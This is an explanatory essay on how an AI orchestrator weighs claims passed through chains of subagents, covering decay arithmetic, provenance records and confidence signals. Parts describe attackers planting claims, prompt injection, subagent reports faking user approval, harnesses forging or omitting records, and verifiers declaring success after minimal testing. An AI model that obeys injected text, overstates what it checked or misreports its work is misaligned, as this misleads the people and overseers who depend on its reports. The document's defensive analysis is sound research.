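# How an AI orchestrator should weigh claims relayed through chains of subagents

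## Relayed claims and why their weight is in question

An AI orchestrator is a language model that divides a task, assigns the parts to other models, called subagents, and combines what they report. A subagent may report to the orchestrator directly or through another subagent. Developers use such arrangements for web research, programming and customer support, where a single model would have to read more than it can handle well at once. As a result, the orchestrator often acts on claims about things it has never examined. It may write a report or change a program based on a sentence that two or three other models have already rephrased.

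A claim is a statement that can be true or false, unlike an instruction or an approval. A hop is the passing of a message from one model to the next, and a claim's relay path is the sequence of sources and models through which it reached the orchestrator. Discounting a relayed claim means giving it less evidential weight than the same claim would have first-hand. Whether, and by how much, an orchestrator should discount its subagents' claims is an open question with several competing answers.

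### Why the orchestrator sees only a summary

A language model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Response quality can fall as the window fills up, and Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* recommends subagents partly to keep irrelevant material out. In its example, a support agent diagnosing a technical fault also needs to know about the customer's order. A subagent reads the order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens long, and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that the support agent needs, such as the order's status and purchase date.

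Subagents compress more on research tasks. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of the company's guidance, reports that a subagent typically uses tens of thousands of tokens and returns 1,000 to 2,000. Returning everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer describes asking an orchestrator to check on its running agents. A tool then pulled one subagent's raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main thread.

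Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this arrangement in Claude's Research feature. A lead agent analyses the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, usually three to five at once, each with its own context window. The subagents run their own searches, judge the results and send their findings to the lead agent, which combines them and either starts more subagents or stops. On an internal test, a version with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

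Once the lead agent has stopped searching, it passes everything to a CitationAgent, which goes through the documents and the report to find the passages that support each statement. These citations let a human reader trace a claim, but they are added after the lead agent has decided which findings to rely on and whether to look further. When it made those decisions, its only information about the sources came from the subagents' reports.

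Anthropic's engineers also recommend having subagents save their output to a file or another external store and give the lead agent a short reference to it, to limit the "game of telephone". They find that this works best for structured outputs such as code, reports and charts. Storing the output keeps later summaries from changing its wording, but this helps only if the orchestrator opens the file, and a stored report is still one model's account of what a page contained.

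Relay paths have since grown longer. Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) announced that subagents in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could start their own subagents, and Anthropic's current documentation puts the default limit at three layers below the main conversation. The agent framework OpenClaw allows five. In Claude Code, the parent sees a subagent's final result but not its intermediate steps. Even a subagent that looks something up on the web may not have read the page itself. According to Anthropic's reference for the tool, for most pages Claude sends a question to a separate model call, which reads the text and returns an answer. That answer can leave out anything Claude didn't ask about. Under the default limit, a sentence on a web page can therefore pass through the model that reads the page and three layers of subagents, four models in all, before it reaches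 the orchestrator.

Claude Code can resume many finished subagents with their full history, so an orchestrator that doubts a report can ask the subagent what the page contained. But an orchestrator has little reason to doubt a claim reported in a short, confident sentence.

### One claim, two hops

Suppose a programmer asks an orchestrator whether a project's software libraries are safe to use. On a discussion page, a user has written that they think version 4.2 of one library may have a flaw. One subagent reads the page and summarises it as "a user reports a flaw in version 4.2". A second subagent condenses the summaries for several libraries to a line each, and the orchestrator reads "version 4.2 has a flaw".

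Neither subagent invented anything outright. The reading subagent turned "thinks" and "may" into "reports", which is common in summaries. The condensing subagent then dropped the user, removing the last sign that this was one person's opinion. The change from "a flaw" to "the flaw" also suggests a known defect. The claim passed through only two subagents between the page and the orchestrator, but the orchestrator received a stranger's suspicion stated as a fact about the library.

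The final claim could be wrong for three quite different reasons.

The claim could be false at the source. Perhaps the user misconfigured the library and blamed the new version. Even if both subagents had copied the post word for word, the orchestrator would then have received a faithful account of a mistake. The choice of source matters most here. Early on, human testers of Anthropic's Research system noticed that its agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. The engineers added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped. An orchestrator that receives only a finding cannot tell which kind of source it came from.

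The claim could have changed in transit, as it did in the example. Omission can do as much damage as rewording. If a maintainer had replied further down the page that nobody could reproduce the problem, and the reading subagent had checked only whether the page mentioned any flaws, it would not have passed the reply on. Anthropic's engineers saw something similar when they divided agents into planner, implementer, tester and reviewer roles. Every handoff degraded the information, and in one experiment the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. This is an observation from practice, with no figure for how much was lost. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how fast claims degrade.

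An attacker could also have planted the claim. Someone who knows how to break into version 4.1 could write the post to get projects to go back to it. Like an honest mistake, a planted claim is false at the source, but the attacker is also trying to get it through. They can pick wording that will survive a summary and repeat it on several pages, so that separate subagents seem to confirm one another. They may also try prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction.

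All three cases look the same to the orchestrator. It has one line about version 4.2, which would read the same whether the user was mistaken, a subagent overstated the claim, or the post was bait. But the cases need different remedies. Exact copying would prevent a subagent from overstating the claim, but it would also deliver an attacker's sentence unchanged.

### Hops that add evidence

A claim should lose weight as it passes through a model only if that model merely retells it. The condensing subagent in the example had no information about the library beyond the summary it was given, so its output cannot be better evidence than its input. If that subagent had instead installed version 4.2, run a test for the flaw and seen the test fail, the path would have the same number of hops, but the orchestrator would have far better grounds for belief than if it had read the discussion page itself.

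Anthropic recommends subagents whose only job is to check another agent's work. They avoid much of the telephone problem because they need little context. A tester can run a program against its requirements without knowing how another agent came to write it. But the most significant failure Anthropic reports is a verifier that runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. An orchestrator that reads only "verified" must therefore trust that the verifier tested thoroughly, just as it would have to trust any other summary.

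Agreement can mislead in the same way. When the lead agent in the Research system gave its subagents short, vague instructions, some ran exactly the same searches. If two subagents find the same post and both report a flaw in version 4.2, the orchestrator receives two reports but only one piece of evidence. What each model did is a better guide to a claim's weight than how many models passed it on or agreed with it.

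### Belief and authority

Developers have gone further towards settling what a relayed claim entitles an orchestrator to do than how far the orchestrator should believe it. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Claude takes instructions from "principals", meaning Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on the model and the users. When Claude acts as an orchestrator, whatever its subagents return counts as a conversational input, like a search result or a shared document. Claude should treat instructions in such inputs as information and has no duty to obey them.

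Claude Code builds part of this into the software. It puts a header on each report returned as a subagent's result, stating that any instructions or claims of approval in the report are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. It also scans reports for text that imitates its own system messages or mentions permission settings, and marks what it finds. If the condensing subagent had added that the user had already approved a return to version 4.1, the orchestrator would have grounds to ignore that claim and ask the user.

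The orchestrator still can't tell from any of this whether version 4.2 has the flaw. The sentence contains no instruction, claims no approval and imitates no system message, so neither the header nor the scan would catch it, but it can still do harm. For example, if the user said at the outset to replace any library with a known flaw, the orchestrator already has the authority to act, and whether it makes an unnecessary, perhaps dangerous, downgrade depends only on how much it believes one relayed line. The constitution is much less specific about how much to believe such a line. It asks for good judgement, and suggests that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, while treating unreliable websites with scepticism. A subagent's summary of a website falls somewhere between the two.

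An orchestrator may also be nearly certain of the flaw and still have no permission to touch the project. Even if it thinks the claim is improbable, it can properly check the library's release notes, because that takes a minute and needs no special approval.

Researchers and developers have proposed four ways to set the weight of a relayed claim:

- Compute the discount from the path. The orchestrator, or software around it, estimates how reliable the source and each hop are and lowers the claim's weight to match, so that a stranger's guess retold twice would count for little.
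- Keep the source, the evidence and the doubt attached. Each model passes on a provenance record with the claim, which states where it came from, what supports it, how well, and which models handled it. The orchestrator would then read that one user suspects a flaw in version 4.2, and would know which page to open.
- Apply fixed rules to untrusted content. Software outside the model labels whatever came from the open web, and the label stays on however many models rephrase the text. The orchestrator could mention the flaw in its answer but could not change the project because of it, however convincing the report.
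- Train the orchestrator to judge. Developers give it practice on tasks in which some subagents are mistaken or misleading, and reward it for relying on each of them to the right degree. The weight then comes from the model's own assessment of the report in front of it, including whether this one is worth checking.

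## First view: compute the discount from the path

The idea that a report loses weight at a calculable rate as people pass it on is more than three hundred years old. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke started from a rule of English law that a court would accept an attested copy of a record but never a copy of a copy. He extended the rule to testimony in general, writing that "each remove weakens the force of the proof". In 1699, George Hooper quantified the loss in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*. If one reporter gives five-sixths of full certainty, a report passed through two such reporters gives 25/36, and through three, 125/216. At 100/106 per reporter, a figure Hooper took from 6% interest, certainty falls to a half after twelve reporters, when he thought the report was as likely to be false as true. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814),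 Laplace imagined an account of an event passed down through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, and put the event's probability at less than one in eight.

Both men multiplied reliabilities, so their results shrink towards zero as the chain grows. It is a mistake to read those results as the probability that the event happened. A long line of careless witnesses leaves listeners with whatever they believed before anyone spoke, because it gives no evidence against the event. The modern calculation keeps the multiplication but applies it to a different quantity.

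### How a yes/no claim decays

Take the claim that version 4.2 of the library has a flaw. Suppose that each model passing it on turns "flaw" into "no flaw", or the reverse, with probability e. Let a be the probability that the message is correct before a hop. After the hop it is correct in two cases: it was correct and the model left it alone, or it was wrong and the model happened to flip it back. The new accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Subtract one half, and the expression becomes (1 − 2e)(a − ½). Each hop therefore multiplies the message's margin over a coin toss by 1 − 2e, and after n hops the accuracy is

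½ + (a₀ − ½)(1 − 2e)ⁿ

where a₀ is the accuracy of the original source.

Suppose the discussion page gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the flaw exists, and that e is 0.05. The source's margin over chance is then 0.4, and each hop preserves 90% of it. The likelihood ratio in the table is the probability of a "flaw" report if there is a flaw, divided by the probability of the same report if there is none. An orchestrator multiplies its prior odds of a flaw by this ratio to get its new odds.

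| Hops | Accuracy (also the belief from an even prior) | Likelihood ratio | Belief from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 6.1 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 3.8 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.2% |

As the path gets longer, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 and the report stops affecting the orchestrator's estimate. An orchestrator that gave the flaw a 1% chance before the report returns to 1%, and one that had already read a security advisory and gave it 80% returns to 80%. The weakened report gives neither of them evidence that version 4.2 is sound. After twenty hops, 12% of the source's margin over guesswork is left. This matches Laplace's figure of less than one in eight, but here it isn't the probability that the claim is true. An orchestrator that treated it as that probability would reject true claims just because they had been relayed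 many times.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove the same law for chains of AI agents as their Proposition 8. They define a message's bias as twice its accuracy minus one, and show that L hops multiply the bias by γ to the power L, where γ is 1 − 2ε and ε is the chance that a hop flips the message. In their model, a longer message preserves more, which raises γ, but it uses more tokens. They also show that for numerical claims, such as how much a new version slows a program down, each hop adds a fixed amount to the average squared error, so this error grows linearly with the length of the chain. Both results assume that no new evidence enters along the way.

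A yes/no claim is a special case because it can be wrong in only one way. In an example from Laplace, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers. The announcement raises the probability that 79 was drawn from one in a thousand to 90%, because a false report would have had to pick 79 out of 999 wrong numbers. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white, and the same witness announces white, the probability that the ball is white is below 1%, because any false report of a black ball must be "white". Similarly, a relayed error code or version number can deserve more weight than "there is a flaw" from an equally reliable chain, provided that mistakes are spread over many possible values.

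### Bayesian updating in the orchestrator

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that the orchestration layer do this arithmetic explicitly. They leave the language models unchanged, partly because tests have found that models' own updating often breaks rules that Bayesian updating would obey. A model can also assign high probability to its next word while the question is still open. Their controller keeps a probability for each possible answer. When subagent i sends a message, the controller multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that message under that answer, raised to a power αᵢ, and rescales the results to add up to one.

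The exponent αᵢ sets how much weight the controller gives the subagent's message, from none at 0 to full weight at 1. If αᵢ is one half, a report with a likelihood ratio of 3.8 counts as the square root of 3.8, about 1.9, and moves a 50% prior to 66% instead of 79%.

The controller estimates the likelihood by fitting a model to past tasks for which it has both the subagent's message and the eventual outcome, such as whether a program passed its tests. This lets it weigh claims that come without a probability, such as "version 4.2 has a flaw". If this subagent's flat statements of this kind have been right seven times in ten, the controller can give the next one that weight, however confident it sounds. Papamarkou and colleagues would calibrate a subagent's stated confidence in the same way, because it can be systematically too high.

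They also suggest a way to set the exponents. For each past task, the controller records the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer based on the subagent's message. It adds up these losses to get a total L for each subagent, then gives the subagent a weight proportional to exp(−βL), where β is a sensitivity setting. Finally, it scales the weights to sum to one and multiplies them by a chosen maximum to get the exponents.

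Suppose the controller has treated every message from two subagents as 90% likely to be right, and that over ten tasks the first was right nine times and the second seven. A correct message adds 0.11 to a subagent's loss and a wrong one adds 2.3, so the total losses are about 3.3 and 7.6. With β at 0.5 and a maximum of 1, the exponents are 0.9 and 0.1. A report with a nominal likelihood ratio of 9 then counts as 7.2 from the first subagent and 1.2 from the second.

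That seems too harsh. A source that is right seven times in ten should get a ratio of about 2.3, but this scheme gives it almost no weight. The weights compare subagents by their accumulated losses, so the gap between them widens as the record grows. A subagent also accumulates more loss by handling more tasks. Papamarkou and colleagues offer the scheme as one example and mention tuning the exponents on held-out tasks instead, which looks safer.

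An explicit probability also helps the orchestrator decide when to check. Suppose it is about to downgrade the library, which would waste an hour if the downgrade were needless. After three hops the report has a 21% chance of being wrong, so acting on it wastes about twelve and a half minutes on average, and a ten-minute test that would settle the question is worth running. If the orchestrator had read the post directly, the expected waste would be six minutes, and the test would take longer than the time it saved.

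Papamarkou and colleagues propose designs but report no experiments. They accept that ordinary prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks, where errors are easy to correct, and that there is little evidence so far that systems perform worse without an explicit probability layer. They base their case on longer and costlier tasks, where uncertainty accumulates and sources overlap.

### Separating doubt from ignorance

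An orchestrator may give the flaw a 50% chance because twenty good reports are evenly split, or because it has heard nothing at all. A single probability cannot distinguish these cases. Audun Jøsang's subjective logic replaces that probability with three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) places it among the early methods for modelling trust between users, in the 2000s, before the field shifted towards machine learning.

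The orchestrator can calculate the three numbers from counts of evidence. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) gives p pieces of evidence for a proposition and n against it a belief of p/(p + n + 2), a disbelief of n/(p + n + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(p + n + 2). If a subagent has given seven good reports and one bad one, the orchestrator's opinion of it is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

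Now let the subagent hold the opinion (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) about the flaw. The discounting operator multiplies the subagent's belief and disbelief by the orchestrator's belief in the subagent, and assigns everything else to uncertainty:

- belief: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- disbelief: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

A second hop through an equally trusted subagent would lower belief to 0.29 and raise uncertainty to 0.66. Belief shrinks along the chain as Hooper's certainty did, but the lost belief becomes uncertainty, so a messenger's unreliability never counts as evidence that the claim is false.

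One of the operator's well-known faults is that discounting results before combining them gives a different answer from combining them first. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob runs two independent sets of experiments and tells Alice about both. If Alice discounts each result and then combines them, her belief is 0.314 and her uncertainty is 0.345. If Bob combines them first and Alice discounts the total, she gets 0.227 and 0.449 from the same information. The first order counts Alice's trust in Bob twice, so she ends up too sure. An orchestrator using this operator would therefore reach different beliefs depending on whether a subagent merged its findings before reporting. Škorić and colleagues fix this by scaling the amount of evidence behind an opinion instead of the opinion itself, which makes the two orders agree.

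Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, object on other grounds. They think that if a source asserts a claim with complete certainty, the listener's belief and disbelief in the claim should equal its trust and distrust in the source. In the example, this gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), whereas the standard operator gives (0.7, 0, 0.3). One of their alternative operators estimated the ground truth better than the standard one on both of the measures they used. The right rule depends on how subagents fail, so a developer would have to look at actual failures to choose one. If a failing subagent produces noise, its bad record is not evidence for or against the claim, and the standard operator is right. If its failures tend to reverse the truth, as in the flip model above, part of its record does count against the claim.

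### Two reports from one post

Agreement between independent witnesses is strong evidence. In one of Laplace's cases, one witness tells the truth nine times in ten and another seven times in ten. If both report the same one of two equally likely numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. Laplace assumes that the witnesses have no secret agreement.

Two subagents that report the flaw from the same post break this condition even if they don't coordinate. After one hop, each report has a likelihood ratio of 6.1. If the orchestrator multiplies the two ratios, it gets about 38 and a belief of 97%, which would be correct for two independent posts. For a single post, it has to sum over what the post could have said. If there is a flaw, the post says so with probability 0.9, and both subagents pass that on correctly with probability 0.95 × 0.95. Adding the small chance that the post said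 "no flaw" and both subagents flipped it gives a 0.8125 probability that both report a flaw. If there is no flaw, the same calculation gives 0.0925. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8.8, and the belief is 90%.

The second report adds some support because it makes a relay error less likely. But it is only evidence of what the post said, and the post itself has a likelihood ratio of 9, so even a thousand more reports of it could not take the ratio past 9. Locke argued that "no probability can rise higher than its first original", and that a claim resting on one witness gains nothing when hundreds of others cite him.

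A controller that suspects overlap can lower the exponents. With α at one half for each report, the pair counts as 6.1 in total, a little under the correct 8.8 and far below 38. This is cautious, but it would discard most of the evidence if the two subagents had read different posts.

### What a check changes

In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) computes the reliability of a delegation chain as the product of the reliabilities of its hops. Three agents that are each right 85% of the time give a correct final answer about 61% of the time. The flip formula gives 67% for the same error rate and a perfect source, because it also counts cases in which two errors cancel. The product suits tasks with many possible wrong answers, where a second mistake rarely corrects the first.

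A checking step raises the reliabilities being multiplied. If a check catches a share v of a hop's errors and the system corrects them, the hop's reliability rises from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v). Checks that catch half the errors raise each 85% to 92.5%, and the three-agent chain goes from 61% to 79%. The gain increases with the chain's length. In Mittal's simulation, which uses stipulated reliabilities and no language models, a chain of five unverified agents at 55% each is right about 5% of the time, while a chain of five agents at 92% each, with checks that catch half the errors, stays above 80%. Part of that difference comes from the better agents, since five of them would be right 66% of the time without any checks.

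The same arithmetic applies to the library. If a check at every hop halves the flip rate to 0.025, accuracy after five hops is 0.81 instead of 0.74. A perfect check of this kind would restore accuracy to the original 0.90 at most, because it compares the message with the post, and the post may be wrong.

Testing the library directly has no such ceiling. Suppose a test detects the flaw 80% of the time when it exists and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it does not, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. Combined with the three-hop report's ratio of 3.8, a positive result raises an even prior to 98%, and a negative result lowers it to 44%. One test outweighs the relay path in either direction, as long as its result reaches the orchestrator intact and its errors are independent of the post's.

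### Where the calculation can go wrong

All these figures depend on error rates that the orchestrator may not know. For a five-hop path from the same source, the likelihood ratio is 6.2 if e is 0.01 and 1.3 if e is 0.15. The first is often worth acting on, but the second is almost no evidence. Defenders of the calculation reply that developers can measure the rate. Liu and colleagues suggest putting known answers into messages of a given length and counting how often the receiver reads them wrongly, and Mittal suggests giving agents tasks whose answers the caller already knows. The measured rates may not hold for a new task or model version, so developers need to remeasure them regularly. Some conclusions don't depend on the rate. Liu and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who sees all the original messages can do at least as well as one who sees only what intermediaries produced from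 them. An orchestrator that knows nothing about e therefore still has reason to prefer the page to the summary when both are equally easy to read.

Errors may also run mostly in one direction. In the library example, the subagents dropped "thinks" and "may", and summaries seem much more likely to drop such words than to add them. Suppose models never lose a reported flaw but turn "no flaw" into "flaw" one time in ten at each hop. After three hops, a report of "flaw" has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, while a report of "no flaw" still favors there being no flaw by nine to one, the same as when it was first posted. The symmetric formula with the same average error rate gives 3.8 in both directions. This is a serious objection to using a single discount per path, but Bayesian updating can handle it if the controller uses two error rates for each hop instead of one. The controller could then rightly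 give different weights to alarming and reassuring reports from the same subagent.

Dependent errors are harder to deal with. Copies of one model tend to misread the same passage in the same way, so a majority vote among them may not correct the mistake. Liu and colleagues work out when voting can make up for losses in relay. When reports are only slightly better than chance, a majority of three independent ones multiplies their margin over chance by 1.5. A hop with e at 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9, so each layer of voting and relaying multiplies it by 1.35. Shared failures reduce this gain, but at that error rate layers still help as long as the correlation between the voters' errors is below about 0.78. If e is 0.15, the limit falls to 0.14, and above it every added layer brings the answer closer to chance. Liu and colleagues confirmed these boundaries in synthetic simulations, not with live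 models. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend the usual remedy, tempering the likelihoods, but they also list the pooling of evidence from shared models and shared searches as an open research problem.

Using path length as a stand-in for quality is defensible only when the orchestrator knows nothing else about the hops. Hooper saw that hops differ. He thought a written copy might keep 100/101 of its certainty, so certainty would fall to half after about seventy copyings, compared with twelve at his 100/106. The formula allows for this if each hop has its own error rate and the orchestrator multiplies the separate factors. One careless condensing step with an error rate of 0.2 does nearly as much damage as five ordinary hops at 0.05, while a subagent that copies a passage exactly does almost none.

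Deliberate deception distorts the calculation most. Laplace returned to his witness who announces number 79 and supposed that the man had bet on it, so that when he lied he would choose 79 one time in nine. He is as truthful as before, but the probability that 79 came up falls from 90% to 7.5%. Someone who plants a claim on a discussion page is also an interested witness, and an accuracy rate measured on ordinary posts does not apply to him. Song and Barber note that reputation scores are also open to collusion and fake identities, so an attacker may be able to build a good record first. It is sensible to assign a lower accuracy to any source that strangers can write to, but the right figure depends on how much an attacker wants this particular claim believed, and past outcomes are a poor guide to that.

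To use most of the remedies, the orchestrator needs information about who wrote the post, which models handled the claim and whether two reports came from the same page. Without that information, multiplying likelihood ratios is mostly guesswork.

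## Second view: keep the source, the evidence and the doubt attached

On the second view, subagents should pass on whatever a reader needs to judge a claim, and the orchestrator should judge the claim from that. An orchestrator has to estimate a discount for each hop only because the hops hide the original evidence. If the user's sentence about version 4.2 arrived with the line "version 4.2 has a flaw", the orchestrator could see that the line overstates what the user said.

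### What a provenance record contains

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a provenance record with five fields. For the library, it might reach the orchestrator like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 may have a flaw |
| Support status | Unsupported: one user's suspicion, with no test or confirmation |
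| Source | Address of the discussion page, name of the user, date of the post |
| Evidence | The user's sentence, copied word for word |
| Transmission history | Subagent A read the page; subagent B condensed A's summary without opening the page |

The claim keeps its "may", which both subagents dropped in the original example. The orchestrator can see from the status that nobody has tested the claim, however many models have repeated it. The source matters most when another subagent also reports a flaw. If both records cite the same post, the orchestrator has only one piece of evidence and can use the likelihood ratio of 8.8 from the earlier calculation instead of 38.

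The copied sentence is the main replacement for the discount. In the earlier example, three hops reduced the post's likelihood ratio from 9 to 3.8. An exact copy of the post restores it to 9, because the orchestrator no longer depends on the retellings. The orchestrator still has to estimate how often a stranger's suspicion is right, which it can't learn from any record of the relay.

The evidence and the transmission history need separate fields. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. Suppose the heading "Known issues" on the discussion page led subagent A to write "flaw". The heading belongs in the transmission history, but it isn't evidence about version 4.2. The survey gives the example of a false item in an agent's memory,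 which can cause an action while supporting nothing. An orchestrator can therefore have a complete log of a subagent's steps and still have no reason to believe the result.

### Five models in a row

Cao and Dou tested whether such records keep a claim stable. They used only claims labeled "NOT ENOUGH INFO" in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The label means that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Each claim went through five stages. At each stage, a small open-weight model with no memory of earlier stages wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although it had nothing to verify the claim against.

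In some chains a single model handled all five stages. In the mixed chain, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B handled one stage each, in that order. A separate classifier then compared each output with the original claim. If each implied the other, the claim had kept its meaning. If the output implied the claim but the claim did not imply the output, a model had added something. The results after the fifth stage were:

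| Outcome | Same model, no record | Same model, record | Mixed chain, no record | Mixed chain, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its meaning | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Gained content | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Lost content | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Drifted to something else | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

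The contradiction rate in the mixed chain without records happens to match the 20.5% that the flip formula gives for five hops at an error rate of 0.05. But the formula assumes that all hops are alike, and most of the contradictions appeared at the Llama and Mistral stages. The Mistral stage also did the most damage overall, reducing the share of claims that kept their meaning from 79.27% to 41.60%.

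Mistral had trouble with the records too. Only 64.60% of its outputs in the mixed chain kept the complete record, compared with at least 99.67% at each of the other four stages. To pass, an output had to be valid JSON, a structured format that software can read, and repeat the status, source, evidence and history that the model had received. Losing a source and making a formatting error therefore both counted as failures. Meanwhile, 95.80% of Mistral's claims kept their meaning, so evidently a claim can be relayed correctly without all the information that an orchestrator needs to weigh it.

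Granite, the next model, scored 99.93%. The check compared Granite's output with the record it had received, so a faithful copy of an already damaged record would also pass.

Records preserved the claim's meaning far better, but the cause is unclear because Cao and Dou changed several things at once. Models without records rewrote free text, while models with records received the claim in a separate field and returned it in another. In the first three stages of the mixed chain with records, the measured distance in meaning between output and original was 0.000, so the models were almost certainly copying the claim word for word. An instruction to copy one sentence exactly might have worked as well. Testing this would require running the same format with only the claim in it, but Cao and Dou leave tests of single components to future work. The status field was also easy to preserve, because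 every claim in the experiment was unsupported.

The task was also easier than a subagent's usual work. Each claim was a single statement, so a model could copy all of it. A research subagent must leave out most of what it reads, and a record attached to the sentences it keeps does not help with the ones it drops. Cao and Dou also did not check whether the claims were true, and a false claim would have survived just as well as a true one.

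The most important gap for an orchestrator is that the experiment ended with the fifth summary, before any model had to decide how much to believe it. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete provenance chain. Cao and Dou give good reason to expect that a structured record will preserve a claim's wording, but a reader may still ignore the word "unsupported" beside the claim.

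### Doubts that nobody wrote down

The user wrote "may", so a careful subagent can copy that doubt. Subagent A may also have had its own doubts, for example about whether the post described the library or the user's configuration. If it chose one reading and stated it confidently, later agents can't pass those doubts on because the text doesn't mention them.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a component passes on an uncertain decision in a form that looks settled, and the receiver trusts it too much. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the same query both times, although the second choice was nearly a three-way tie.

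Shi and colleagues measure the lost information by entropy, which is zero when a choice is certain. The agent's two states have entropies of about 0.33 and 1.58 bits, but the query it sends is a single fixed choice, so the query's entropy is zero. Any confidence score a later model calculates from the query alone must therefore be the same in both cases. The later model may detect that the search results are poor, but it cannot determine from the query how close the decision was.

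Tidy formats make this worse, because a complete tool call looks ready to run and a filled-in field looks checked. Provenance records have the same problem, since the status field contains "supported" whether the subagent was sure or hesitated before writing it.

Shi and colleagues compare three ways of sending the doubt along:

- A score, such as "60% confident", shows how doubtful the subagent was but not why. The orchestrator cannot tell whether to look for another source, ask the user or rerun a test.
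- A written explanation can name the problem, for example "unclear whether the fault lies in the library or the user's configuration". It covers only the doubts that the subagent puts into words, and its effect may depend on the phrasing.
- A hidden-state signal comes from the numbers inside the model before it commits to an answer. The system can turn these numbers into a risk score, convert them into a few extra inputs for the next model, or pass on part of the internal state directly.

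The researchers tested these signals on Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, which used web search to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from more than one source. They collected twenty answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If the answers fell into many groups, the researchers counted the model as uncertain about that question. A second component then received one answer with one kind of signal and had to judge whether the first model had been uncertain.

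| What the second component received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and written explanation | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden-state signal | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the probability that the component ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one, so random guessing gives 0.5. It is a better guide here than accuracy. Shi and colleagues classed about 79% of 600 questions as highly uncertain in a related count. If the comparison used a similar mix, a component that always answered "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as one that read the explanations.

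The hidden-state signal works best, but few orchestrators could use it today. The system needs access to both models' internals, and the receiver, which may be a different model, has to be able to interpret the signal. People cannot read it either. A written explanation avoids these problems and achieves about two thirds of the hidden-state signal's improvement in AUROC over the answer alone. For now, the best choice for most systems seems to be a sixth field in the record, where each subagent states what it was unsure about and why. In the library example, this field would also point to the next step, checking the user's configuration.

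Still, the experiment used one small model, and it measured whether the second component could detect uncertainty, not whether the first model was wrong. A model that gives the same false answer twenty times counts as certain. If subagent A consistently misreads the post, or if an attacker wrote the post clearly and confidently, all three signals may show no doubt.

### Records that are wrong or forged

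A subagent can invent a source, and an attacker who controls one can write "confirmed by the maintainer" in the status field. Software could keep the record instead of the model, but it can also leave things out, and the orchestrator would then depend on the software just as it depended on the subagent.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agent harnesses, the programs that run agents, call tools for them and log what happened. In all sixteen agent frameworks it audited, only the harness wrote its record. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check. The other three kept a log that the software could only add to, and one of these had a checksum, a short code that reveals later changes.

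A checksum cannot show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a similar seal to Aider, a programming agent, and made the harness write false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the seal passed as valid every time.

Records can also have gaps when nobody intends to deceive. The programming agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records showed that anything had been left out.

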